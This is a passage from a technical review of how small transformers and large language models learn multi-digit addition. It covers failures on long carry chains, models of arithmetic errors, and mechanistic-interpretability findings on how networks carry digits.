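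Kaiser and Sutskever trained networks with about 30,000 weights on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The best made no errors when tested on addition and multiplication of numbers up to 2,000 bits long. On addition, a standard recurrent network with attention scored 73% at 25 bits and 0% at 100. These are the best results from 729 runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few runs worked at 2,000 bits. Even so, the increase from 20 to 2,000 bits is far larger than any of the transformers described earlier achieved.

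Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, extended the work to decimal numbers and looked for problems the trained networks got wrong. The networks got more than 99% of random sums right on numbers much longer than those in training, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as an error. They failed far more often on sums with long carries.

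In binary, a column passes a carry along if its two bits total 1, which happens half the time. The chance that a carry continues through k columns is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, compared with 10⁻ᵏ in decimal. The binary networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns, and most of the decimal ones became unreliable after 6. In both cases, the chance of a carry travelling that far is about one in a million. This suggests the networks learned to handle carries only up to the lengths found in random training problems.

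Price and colleagues point out that random test problems will not reveal such a failure either. Even a random 2,000-bit sum has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of containing a carry that passes through 20 or more columns.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal network with 1,121 random seeds to see how often training did better. For each network, they measured how far a carry could travel before the network got more than half of the sums wrong. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for 5.5%. The best network reached 112 digits. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

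Testing on random sums could hardly have distinguished these two groups. If a network failed whenever a carry passed through seven or more consecutive columns whose digits add up to nine, the failure would appear in only about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000.

Price and colleagues also added long carries to the training problems, which had 20-digit numbers. The resulting networks could usually carry across 20 digits but not across 30.

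They found similar gaps in multiplication. A network that made errors on fewer than 1% of random products of 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 but failed on 000…002 × 000…002, with 99 zeros in front of each 2. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers with zeros in front. In the published examples, the answers to 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 in this form end in 7, 14, 21 and 28, with stray digits further left. These endings are multiples of 7, so the errors are unlikely to be random.

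Networks trained with different seeds failed on different problems with added zeros, and Price and colleagues say that averaging several networks removes these errors. But averaging would not help with long carries, because the networks consistently failed on them.

The failures on long carries fit the definition of a proxy algorithm because they are systematic and affect an identifiable class of problems. The answers do not show how the networks handle carries internally. The networks might check a fixed number of columns, or pass the carry along in a signal that weakens at every step until it is lost.

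### Hard carries in transformers

Zhou and colleagues at Apple found a similar gap in transformers. With index hints, their networks generalised well to random 50-digit sums in both digit orders. They also tested the networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain. A three-digit example of such a sum is 381 + 619 = 1000.

On this hard-carry test, networks that wrote the leading digit first did not generalise to longer numbers at all. Most networks that wrote the units first scored 100% when their training problems included numbers with more than 40 digits. The random test could not have revealed this difference. If it used 320 sums, the default in these experiments, it had only about a 6% chance of containing a carry that passed through five or more columns whose digits summed to nine.

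The difference makes sense given what each kind of network has to compute. A network that writes the units first can read the carry from its own output, even in the middle of a chain. About one column in 20 of a random sum totals 9 and receives a carry, so training includes many examples of passing a carry on, and a chain of 50 columns only requires the network to repeat that step.

A network that writes the leading digit first has to look ahead for carries. The program that Zhou and colleagues wrote for this order does so by counting. In 478 + 326, the columns total 7, 9 and 14, and the program works as follows:

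1. It counts the columns from the left, skipping those that total 9. The hundreds column gets the number 1, the tens column keeps the number 1, and the units column gets the number 2.
2. The units column starts a carry and has the number 2, so the program looks for the first column numbered 1.
3. That is the hundreds column, where the carry ends. The leading digit is therefore 7 + 1 = 8.

All the nines in a run share a number with the column to their left, so the program can find the end of a chain of any length in one lookup. But a simpler rule that checks only the next few columns gives the same answers on nearly all random sums. Training on random sums therefore does little to favour the full method over this rule. The failure on the hard-carry test is consistent with such a rule, although low scores alone do not show which rule the network learned.

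Putting the units first may not be enough if the network cannot use earlier digits of its answer to compute later ones. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU also put the units first, but it produced the whole answer at once, so each carry had to propagate inside the network.

A later experiment found the same contrast between digit orders. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on units-first sums of up to 16 digits, then had it answer slightly longer problems and trained it on its own answers. After many rounds of this, the network was nearly perfect at 100 digits. Because random sums hardly ever contain long carry chains, the researchers also built a test with many examples of each chain length. Networks that wrote the units first were nearly perfect on it, while those that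 wrote the leading digit first got about 80% right on sums with 20 cascading carries.

A hard-carry test is especially important with this method because the network's errors become training examples in the next round. For harder tasks, the researchers filter the answers by majority vote, but this cannot remove an error that most of the models make.

### Training on long carries

Zhou and colleagues at Apple then changed the training problems so that a short look-ahead rule would no longer fit them. In their balanced carry sampling, they first choose the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the length of the first number equally likely. They place the chain at a random position in that number and choose the second number to produce it. About half of the 40-digit training problems have a chain of more than 20 columns, which random sampling would almost never produce.

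With this training, networks that wrote the leading digit first generalised strongly to 50-digit sums, including those on the hard-carry test. The network design and the format had not changed, so the earlier failure came from the training data, not from an inability to represent the full method. The result also supports the diversity condition in the researchers' conjecture, which requires that the training data rule out shorter programs.

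How far the repair extends is less clear, because the training problems contained chains almost as long as those in the test. The numbers had up to 45 digits in training and 50 in testing. Price and colleagues found that their networks could handle 20-digit carries after training on them, but not 30-digit ones. A test with much longer chains is needed to show whether the transformers have a similar limit.

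Balanced sampling could also encourage a different proxy. In the example 381 + 619, every column after the units totals 9, and the answer is a 1 followed by zeros. If the other hard-carry problems have the same form, a network can pass by treating every long run of columns that total 9 as if it receives a carry. The sampling method, as described, adds long runs that do receive one but not long runs that don't, as in 381 + 618 = 999. The rule would therefore fit nearly all of the training problems and could pass both the random test and the hard-carry test.

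There is no direct evidence that these transformers learned this assumption, but a language model has shown a similar weakness on short numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested three checkpoints on several types of sum. The checkpoints scored 96.8% to 100% when a carry passed through every digit, higher than on any other type, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when a sum looked as if it would produce a long carry chain and did not. A good test of carrying therefore needs pairs such as 999999 + 000001 and 999999 + 000000, in which the same run of nines receives a carry in one sum but not in the other.

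*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) increases the share of problems with many carries in its training data for multiplication, so that every number of carries from zero to seven is well represented. This controls how many columns receive a carry, which is different from how far one carry travels.

### Errors with and without a carry

Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that carry propagation is not a major obstacle to length generalisation, because their networks' errors were about as common with a carry as without one. This seems to conflict with the results above.

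This is partly because their main networks wrote the units first, the order that also did well on Apple's hard-carry test. But their evidence covers almost only short carries, because it comes from comparing columns with and without a carry in random sums. In a long random sum, about half the columns receive a carry. Of these carries, 90% come directly from the neighbouring column, 9% pass through one column whose digits add up to nine, and 1% pass through two or more such columns.

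Their test had 1,000 sums at each length. At 100 digits, about 50,000 columns receive a carry, and on average fewer than one of those carries would have passed through five or more columns whose digits add up to nine. A network could get every such carry wrong without visibly affecting the comparison.

The training data, though large, also contained few long carries. Among 30 million random sums of 1 to 40 digits, we would expect about 2,100 with a carry through five or more nines and about 19 with a carry through seven or more. There would probably be none with a carry through nine or more.

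The finding is still good evidence that short carries were not the main cause of the networks' errors. It also counts against a rule like the five-column one as the main cause, because that rule makes errors only in columns that should receive a carry. But the networks may still have such a limit in addition to their other errors. The hard-carry results from Apple make a limit less likely for units-first networks, but the networks Apple tested used a different positional encoding and shorter test numbers.

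The DeepMind researchers suggest that carries are why their networks did worse beyond 60 digits when writing the leading digit first. But the share of random sums with a carry through three or more nines rises only from about 2.5% at 60 digits to 4.3% at 100, so longer carry chains can explain much of that decline only if the networks already had trouble with carries through one or two nines.

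## Wrong rule or slips: addition in large language models

Researchers who train a small network know which examples it trained on. With a large language model, they usually have only its answers, so they have to judge from its errors whether it follows a wrong rule or follows the right rule and sometimes slips.

### How the two kinds of error differ

A wrong rule fails on the same class of problems at any length, while slips add up with the number of steps. If a model slips with probability p at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, it gets the whole problem right with probability

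(1 − p)ⁿ

A one-column version of the five-column carrying rule adds 1 to a column if the digits of the column to its right total 10 or more, and otherwise adds nothing. In 4718 + 3285, the digits total 7, 9, 9 and 13 from left to right. The carry from the units raises the tens total to 10, but the rule uses only the original 9 and adds nothing to the hundreds. It gives 7903 instead of 8003. For 4718 + 3275 it gives the right answer, 7993, because no carry enters the column that totals 9.

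Now take a model that uses column addition but writes a wrong digit in 4.7% of columns, at random. The two would score as follows:

| Test | Wrong rule | Slips |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10-digit sums | 65% | 62% |
| Random 20-digit sums | 40% | 38% |
| Random 50-digit sums | 9% | 9% |
| 10-digit sums with no column of nine | 100% | 62% |
| 10-digit sums where a carry enters a column of nine | 0% | 62% |

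On random sums, the wrong rule's score also falls roughly as (1 − p)ⁿ, because each extra column is another chance for the case it gets wrong to occur, so a curve of that shape is weak evidence of slips. The selected sums in the last two rows distinguish the models immediately. Repeating a sum, for example with the operands swapped, also helps, because the wrong rule fails on the same sum every time, while slips occur on only some attempts.

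### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." The paper does not state how much hidden reasoning the models could do before answering. Scoring was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

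As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model but one, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, usually computed the sum with a short Python program and stayed close to perfect. Its remaining errors came from not running a program or from miscopying the result.

Bie and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers fit one of two descriptions. One is misalignment, where the answer looks like the sum of the operands with one shifted relative to the other. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left before adding gives 5679006. They count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

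The other is a close carry error, in which the first wrong digit from the left is off by one and the column to its right, including any carry it received, totals 9 or 10. The model has carried from a 9 or failed to carry from a 10.

| Model | Errors that fit either description | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
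| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude's errors involved close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither description. These figures count the wrong answers that fit each description, but don't establish what caused them.

#### Misalignment and three-digit tokens

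GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits into a shorter token, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The model was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. Misalignment in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit cycle, and their most common shift was three places, the width of a full token. The models with single-digit tokens had no such cycle and typically misaligned by one place.

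The cycle is good evidence that tokenization affects where these errors occur. It does not show that long tokens cause misalignment in general, because the single-digit models tended to misalign more often overall. GPT-5 also does not switch between following a wrong rule at lengths such as 50 and adding reliably at 51 digits. Its errors are intermittent, although their rate depends on a property of the problem unrelated to arithmetic.

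#### Are close carries independent?

Bie and colleagues tested the slip explanation directly on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They left out answers that were wrong in any other way, then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If mistakes are independent and each close carry has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of exactly i successes followed by a mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. If p is 5%, for example, a model would get 46% of these sums right. For each model, they chose p to match its overall error rate.

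The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which may be easier because it can't depend on another close carry further to the right.

The researchers conclude that the carry errors look largely like independent random failures. But they compared errors across different random sums, so a fixed rule could produce a similar pattern. The one-column rule above would fail at about a quarter of all close carries in random sums, and these failures would be scattered along the numbers much as slips are.

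Splitting the close carries by cause would help distinguish a wrong rule from random slips. In just over half of them, the two digits total 9, so the model has to look further right to know whether the column carries. The others include 5 + 5 with no incoming carry, where the two digits alone determine the carry. A rule with short look-ahead fails only when the digits total 9, while random noise near the threshold should produce errors in both cases. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that off-by-one carry errors became much more frequent when the lower digits put the total close to the point of carrying, which favours noise.

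### An error formula and one exception

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts in total. The models had "thinking", a built-in scratchpad, switched on.

They report that (1 − p)ⁿ does not fit their data well. In their alternative, small errors in attention build up over the whole problem, so the steps are not independent. The total error has q components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c, and the answer is wrong once the total passes a threshold. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, q and a noise rate r. When q is 2, it simplifies to

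accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this with (1 − p)ⁿ, using invented values of r (0.0004) and p (0.0092) chosen so that the two agree at 50 digits:

| Digits | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | 100% | 99.8% | 63% | 22% |
| Independent slips | 91% | 83% | 63% | 40% |

Accumulated noise barely affects accuracy on short problems, then lowers it quickly as problems get longer. This need not contradict the result on close carries, because Bie and colleagues excluded all other errors from that test. Misaligning two numbers causes errors in many columns at once, so counting columns would not predict this kind of mistake.

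The formula fitted every combination of model and task except plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model uses different algorithms at different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. To test this, they told the models, without using the word "addition", to split each number into a list of digits and process the lists by a given procedure. The formula then fitted all three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

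The result supports their suggestion but does not prove it, because the new prompt also made the models write out every intermediate result, which could have changed the errors for other reasons. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) offers some support from a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, which did not appear to use one general rule for sums of different lengths.

Accuracy that follows the formula does not establish that a model uses the right algorithm either. The formula predicts only how accuracy changes with length, and a wrong rule's accuracy can decline smoothly, as the table for the one-column rule shows. Identifying the algorithm also requires evidence of which problems the model gets wrong.

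Raju and Netrapalli also used their theory to reduce errors. If errors occur because the model attends to irrelevant digits, labelling each digit should help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2 and the power of x marks the place value. Flash then did better than it had before, and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Index hints serve the same purpose in small transformers.

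### Carries guessed from one column

Baeumel and colleagues tested for a specific wrong rule and chose problems that would expose it. It is the one-column rule, except that the model guesses whether to carry when the digits of the next column total 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits total 13, so the hundreds digit must be 4. In 147 + 255, they total 9, so a model following the rule would write 3 or 4 with equal probability.

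The models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are older and far smaller than the main models in *AI-rithmetic*. They answered directly, without writing any steps. Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, received 100 sums of each of these types:

| Example | Tens digits total | Carry from the units | Hundreds digit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | No | Right |
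| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | Yes | Right |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | No | Right |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Yes | A guess |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | No | A guess |

Both models did well on the first three types and had trouble with the hundreds digit in the last two. All the sums have three digits, so slips accumulating over more steps can't explain the difference. The rule predicts this class of failures, which makes the result much stronger evidence for a wrong rule than any curve of accuracy against length.

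The agreement between predicted and actual overall scores is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of leading digits right, but they treat the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Gemma scored 97.12% without a worked example and 98.04% with one, and Mistral scored 94.60% and 97.46%. Three of these four scores are above 95%, so the models may get some information from the units.

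The rule also predicts lower accuracy when there are more numbers to add. With four operands, the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 3, so a column whose digits sum to 28 may carry a 2 or a 3. As the number of operands rose, accuracy on the leading digit fell roughly as predicted, though with eight or more it fell further than the rule alone would explain.

Llama-3 seems to look ahead by only one digit when adding, even though it writes three digits per token. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the hundreds digits totalled 9 and received a carry from the tens, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, but not when the hundreds digits added up to 10 or more on their own.

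### What newer models get wrong

The one-column rule does not fit every model of this size. It should fail on about half of the sums in which a carry passes through every digit, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the open model in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, handled these sums better than any others. Familiarity with sums such as 9999 + 1 may have helped.

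The same model was much less accurate when asked to write the units digit first. Its final checkpoint scored 85.9% in the usual order and 56.9% in reverse, and its earliest scored 81.6% and 22.7%. The two orders were tested on different problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. Units-first answers need simpler calculations, but a model trained mostly on numbers written in the usual order has had little training on them.

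Public evidence on the frontier models of 2026 is thinner and mostly concerns other tasks. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check on GitHub, sanand0 (2025) gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. A June 2026 update reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including those for a product of two nine-digit numbers. The write-up does not state whether the models could use tools or reason at length.

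In May 2025, no model had passed the nine-digit problem, but the test program had rounded the expected answer, so an exact answer would have failed at the time. The problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, may well also appear with its product in training text. Seven fixed problems are too few to rule out a wrong rule, though the results suggest that failures of 2025 models are a poor guide to current ones.

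Smaller models still have trouble. *Close enough?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B on multiplication of two- to four-digit numbers, and its accuracy generally fell as the problems required more carrying.

Some errors of newer models are regular. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count items in lists of increasing length. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers on lists longer than those it counted reliably, and 32 of these answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in those cases, so the model had not simply lost count. But it did not make this error every time, so the error falls somewhere between a wrong rule and a slip.

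### Sums in unfamiliar symbols

Column addition does not depend on what the digits look like, so someone who knows it can also add in invented symbols, given a table of what each one stands for. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, use this to test whether a model follows the rule, with numbers up to 2⁶⁴ (20 digits). They also check whether it gives the same answer to A + B and B + A. Failing either test does not prove that the model has learned a wrong rule, since a slip in translating a symbol or in computing one of the two sums would also cause a failure.

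De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, varied the meaning of the symbols while keeping the sums the same. They tested GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek v3 and DeepSeek r1 on five sums with operands of three to five digits, ten times each. In one version, every symbol was a meaningless string of letters. In the most misleading version, the symbols were words that formed a question. For example, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", with "what" standing for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and so on.

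| Model | Meaningless letters | Misleading question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 40% |
| o1 | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100% | 88% |
| DeepSeek r1 | 96% | 40% |

The models sometimes answered the question instead of attempting the sum, but this explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time and still got 60% of the misleading ones wrong. Because the sums never changed, the meaning of the words must have interfered with the addition.

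De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models rely on statistical associations and do not genuinely reason. Their results with meaningless letters make this hard to accept as a general claim, because a model that could add only familiar digits would have failed on those tests too. The scores also do not separate translation from addition.

One answer they print suggests that translation can be the problem. A later model, o3, answered the question about France with 9496 instead of 40896. Since 9496 is exactly 3425 + 6071, the model seems to have dropped the 8 (written as "the") from 34825 and then added correctly. The small network that Lee and colleagues trained made the same kind of mistake when it copied longer numbers.

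### The unknown training data

None of these studies can show that a sum was longer than those the model trained on. The companies behind most of the models do not publish their training data. If accuracy is lower at 100 digits than at 20, the model may have failed to generalise to new lengths, or it may have seen 100-digit sums too rarely to learn them well. In small transformers, an experimenter can tell these two explanations apart by controlling the training set.

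Olmo-3 allows a partial check because its developers publish their data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a search of about 2.6 million records from the later stages of training for the exact sums in its test:

| Length of the sums | Different sums tested | Found in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 98 | 76 |
| 4 digits | 98 | 1 |
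| 6 digits | 98 | 0 |

The single four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000. The search did not cover the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. It also looked only for the same sums, so finding no six-digit matches does not show that six-digit addition was new to the model. The model probably did not succeed on the longer sums by memorising individual answers, but it may have seen other sums of the same length in training.

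The problem matters less when the test keeps length fixed. Mistral and Gemma had trouble with 256 + 142 but not with 252 + 163. Three-digit sums are surely common in any large collection of text, so unfamiliar length does not explain the difference.

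## What inspection of the network adds

Anyone who has a network's weights can examine its intermediate computations as well as its answers. Researchers call the study of these computations mechanistic interpretability. If they could use it to identify a network's rule for carrying digits, they would not have to depend on a test happening to include the sums on which the rule fails.

### Probing, ablation and patching

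Researchers call the vectors that a network's layers compute its activations, and they study them in three main ways:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a simple classifier to read some quantity, such as a carry, from the activations | The activations contain that quantity in a readable form | Whether the network uses it |
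| Ablation | Overwrites a component's output with zeros or with its average over many problems | The network needs the component for these problems | What the component computes |
| Patching | Replaces a component's output with its output on another problem | The component passes on something that differs between the two problems and affects the answer | How the network arrived at it |

Patching allows the most precise predictions. The units carry in 256 + 144 = 400 but not in 256 + 142 = 398. If a certain group of attention heads passes on the carry from the units, copying those heads' outputs from the first problem into the second should make the network write 408. The units digit is still 8, but a carry now enters the tens and continues into the hundreds. Neither sum has the answer 408, so a component that only stored the answer 400 could not produce it.

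### A network that looks two columns ahead

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, writing the leading digit first. In their account, the network works out most answer digits from three columns. One head adds the digits in the column itself. Another detects whether the next column to the right totals less than 9, exactly 9, or 10 or more, and the third detects whether the column after that carries. Ablating the first head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08, as one would expect if those heads deal with carries. Quirke and Barez think the rest of the layer stores the 60 possible combinations as a lookup table, but they did not test this.

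This is a two-column version of the five-column rule described earlier. It gets 45 + 55 = 100 right because the carry passes through only one column whose digits sum to nine. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry passes through two such columns, and the rule gives 0000.

Quirke and Barez write that their analysis predicted this failure and that experiments then confirmed it. In their paper, however, the failure first appears in the training curves. They had sorted the problems by the kind of carry involved, and the loss stayed high on carries through several columns. They describe the attention heads later, which explains a failure they already knew about. They had sorted the problems by working out what any method of addition has to do, so their prediction came more from analysing arithmetic than from inspecting the weights.

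Comparing the rule's predicted failure rate with the network's actual rate is a better check. The rule fails when a carry passes through at least two columns whose digits sum to nine, which happens in a random five-digit sum with probability 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35%. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that a one-layer network of this kind failed on 12,621 of a million sums, or 1.26%. If those sums were random, the two rates agree well. A rule that looked only one column ahead would have failed on about 17%.

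The same paper gives 0901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446. The one-column rule would produce that answer, while the two-column rule would produce 0001. The failure rate fits the two-column rule better, and the printed example may only be an illustration. Still, two published accounts of this small network disagree about which wrong answer it gives, and running the network on this sum would settle the question.

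### Networks that carry correctly

Training on more problems with long carries did not fix the one-layer network, and neither did adding heads, but adding a second layer did. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both. Nearly all the networks had two or more layers, and 60% of the training problems came from known hard cases. Of the 46 networks, 29 failed on fewer than ten problems in a million.

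Quirke and colleagues studied the accurate networks and derived from them a method for writing the leading digit first. The method marks each column as carrying, not carrying or, if its digits total 9, undecided. It then settles the undecided columns by merging them with their neighbours, as in Liu and colleagues' proof about shortcuts, and adds each carry to the next column to the left. An automated search found components for every step in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although the function of a given head varied between networks. In four networks, Quirke and colleagues also used patching to switch only the carry that decides a digit, and exactly that digit changed. They did not find a head that selects the deciding column.

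In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) loosely compares two-layer networks for six-digit addition to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether their map of a five-digit network was complete enough by keeping the 48 components on it and replacing the other 104 with their averages. They count the same head at two tokens as two components. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead. With a harsher kind of replacement, it kept 62%.

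The same check showed that the map of a six-digit network that could also subtract was incomplete. The mapped components alone kept only about 50% of the network's accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The missing parts were attention heads that could substitute for one another, so removing any one of them had made no visible difference. Restoring about ten of them brought accuracy back to at least 94%. Removing components one at a time can therefore miss an important part of a network.

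The patching results are good evidence that these networks do not rely on a short look-ahead, but not that they generalise to other lengths. Each network handles numbers of one length, and the map assigns each step to particular tokens. A network that works this way can carry perfectly with six-digit numbers and still have no component for handling a seventh digit.

### Heuristics or a clock

Most studies of pretrained language models use much shorter problems. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems whose operands and answers each fit into a single token. They found by patching that a few attention heads copy the operands to the last position. The middle and late MLPs (the small networks that each layer applies to every position separately) then produce the answer there.

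They then looked at single neurons, which are individual numbers inside an MLP. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond, for example, when an operand is even. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high performance, and 91% of these fitted one of the simple patterns the researchers had defined.

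Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The remaining types still pushed towards the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had, if anything, more matching neurons than those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

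Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, like a clock face with ten hours. Each unit is a turn of 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

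To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for an operand with values calculated from the formula. This raised the score of the matching answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. They concluded that MLPs 14 to 18 build the representation of a + b and that later MLPs turn it into an answer, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

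Nikankin and colleagues say that the models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models have learned a mathematical one. The two papers largely agree on where the addition happens, and part of their dispute is about how to describe what the neurons do. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 3 is a heuristic in the first account and a reading from the ten-hour clock in the second. They still disagree about whether a single organised calculation produces the sum. Identifying the missing step would settle this, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several.

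In Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel paths, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit. For 47 + 15, knowing that the answer lies between 57 and 66 and ends in 2 is enough to identify it as 62. Quirke and colleagues summarise this method as a combination of lookup tables and estimates of magnitude, unlike the digit-by-digit method of their own networks. The analysis fits either of the other two accounts, since both include signals for size and for the last digit.

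These findings provide little evidence about column addition, because when 47 is a single token, there are no separate digits to align and no carry to pass from one token to another. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with one token per digit might work differently.

### Carries in larger models

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For three-digit operands, the probes detected a carry in any column with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

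This order resembles how a person adds, working out the carries and then writing the answer. However, other probes could read the whole sum at about the same depth as the carries. If the activations contain the operands and their sum, a probe may be able to compute the carries from them even if the model never used carries as a step. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and does not establish that the model propagates carries.

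*The Shape of Addition* studies how Qwen3-4B, which has one token per digit, adds three ten-digit numbers. It proposes that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity by reading the column totals to the right as a decimal. In 256 + 142, the tens total 9 and the units 8, so the value for the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. In 256 + 144, it is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00. Rounding down gives the true carry, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the model's estimate is noisy. The paper fits the noise with a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which explains 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

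On this account, the carry is the weak point. Combining the column total read by a probe with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column total and the carry read by a probe. A correction method based on the two probes also repaired about 30% of the model's wrong digits, so the activations often contained information that the model did not use.

The researchers could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its last-layer activations in a chosen direction, and digits near a carrying threshold needed a smaller push. This is weaker causal evidence than it sounds, because they chose the direction by comparing activations for a 4 with activations for a 5, so it may simply be the direction from one output digit to the next. The researchers say they have not traced the full circuit.

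The continuous carry conflicts with the three-way marks that Quirke and colleagues found, but both accounts could be right because the networks are very different. The two accounts imply different behaviour on long carries. With three-way marks, 999999 + 000001 and 999999 + 000000 are clearly distinct, because the units column carries in the first sum and is undecided in the second, where it counts as not carrying because it receives no carry. With a continuous carry, the values for the leading digit are 1 and 0.99999. Every extra column of nine makes the gap ten times smaller, so a noisy estimate cannot separate them.

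### Shared heads and longer sums

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Training on easier 32-digit tasks as well let some of the networks add numbers of about 32 digits. They inspected the networks and found that this transfer correlates with a network's use of the same attention heads for addition and the easier task.

A plausible explanation is that adding columns without carrying requires the same operand alignment as ordinary addition. A head that has learned to find matching digits at 32 places for the easier task can do so for addition too, and the part of the network that handles carries needs only those digits. This would also explain why the benefit ends at about the length of the easier tasks. But the correlation does not show that sharing heads causes the transfer, because networks that happen to learn both tasks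 well might also end up sharing more heads. The evidence would be stronger if ablating the shared heads destroyed addition at 32 digits, while ablating other heads that are equally important at 16 digits made much less difference.

### Can inspection settle what tests cannot?

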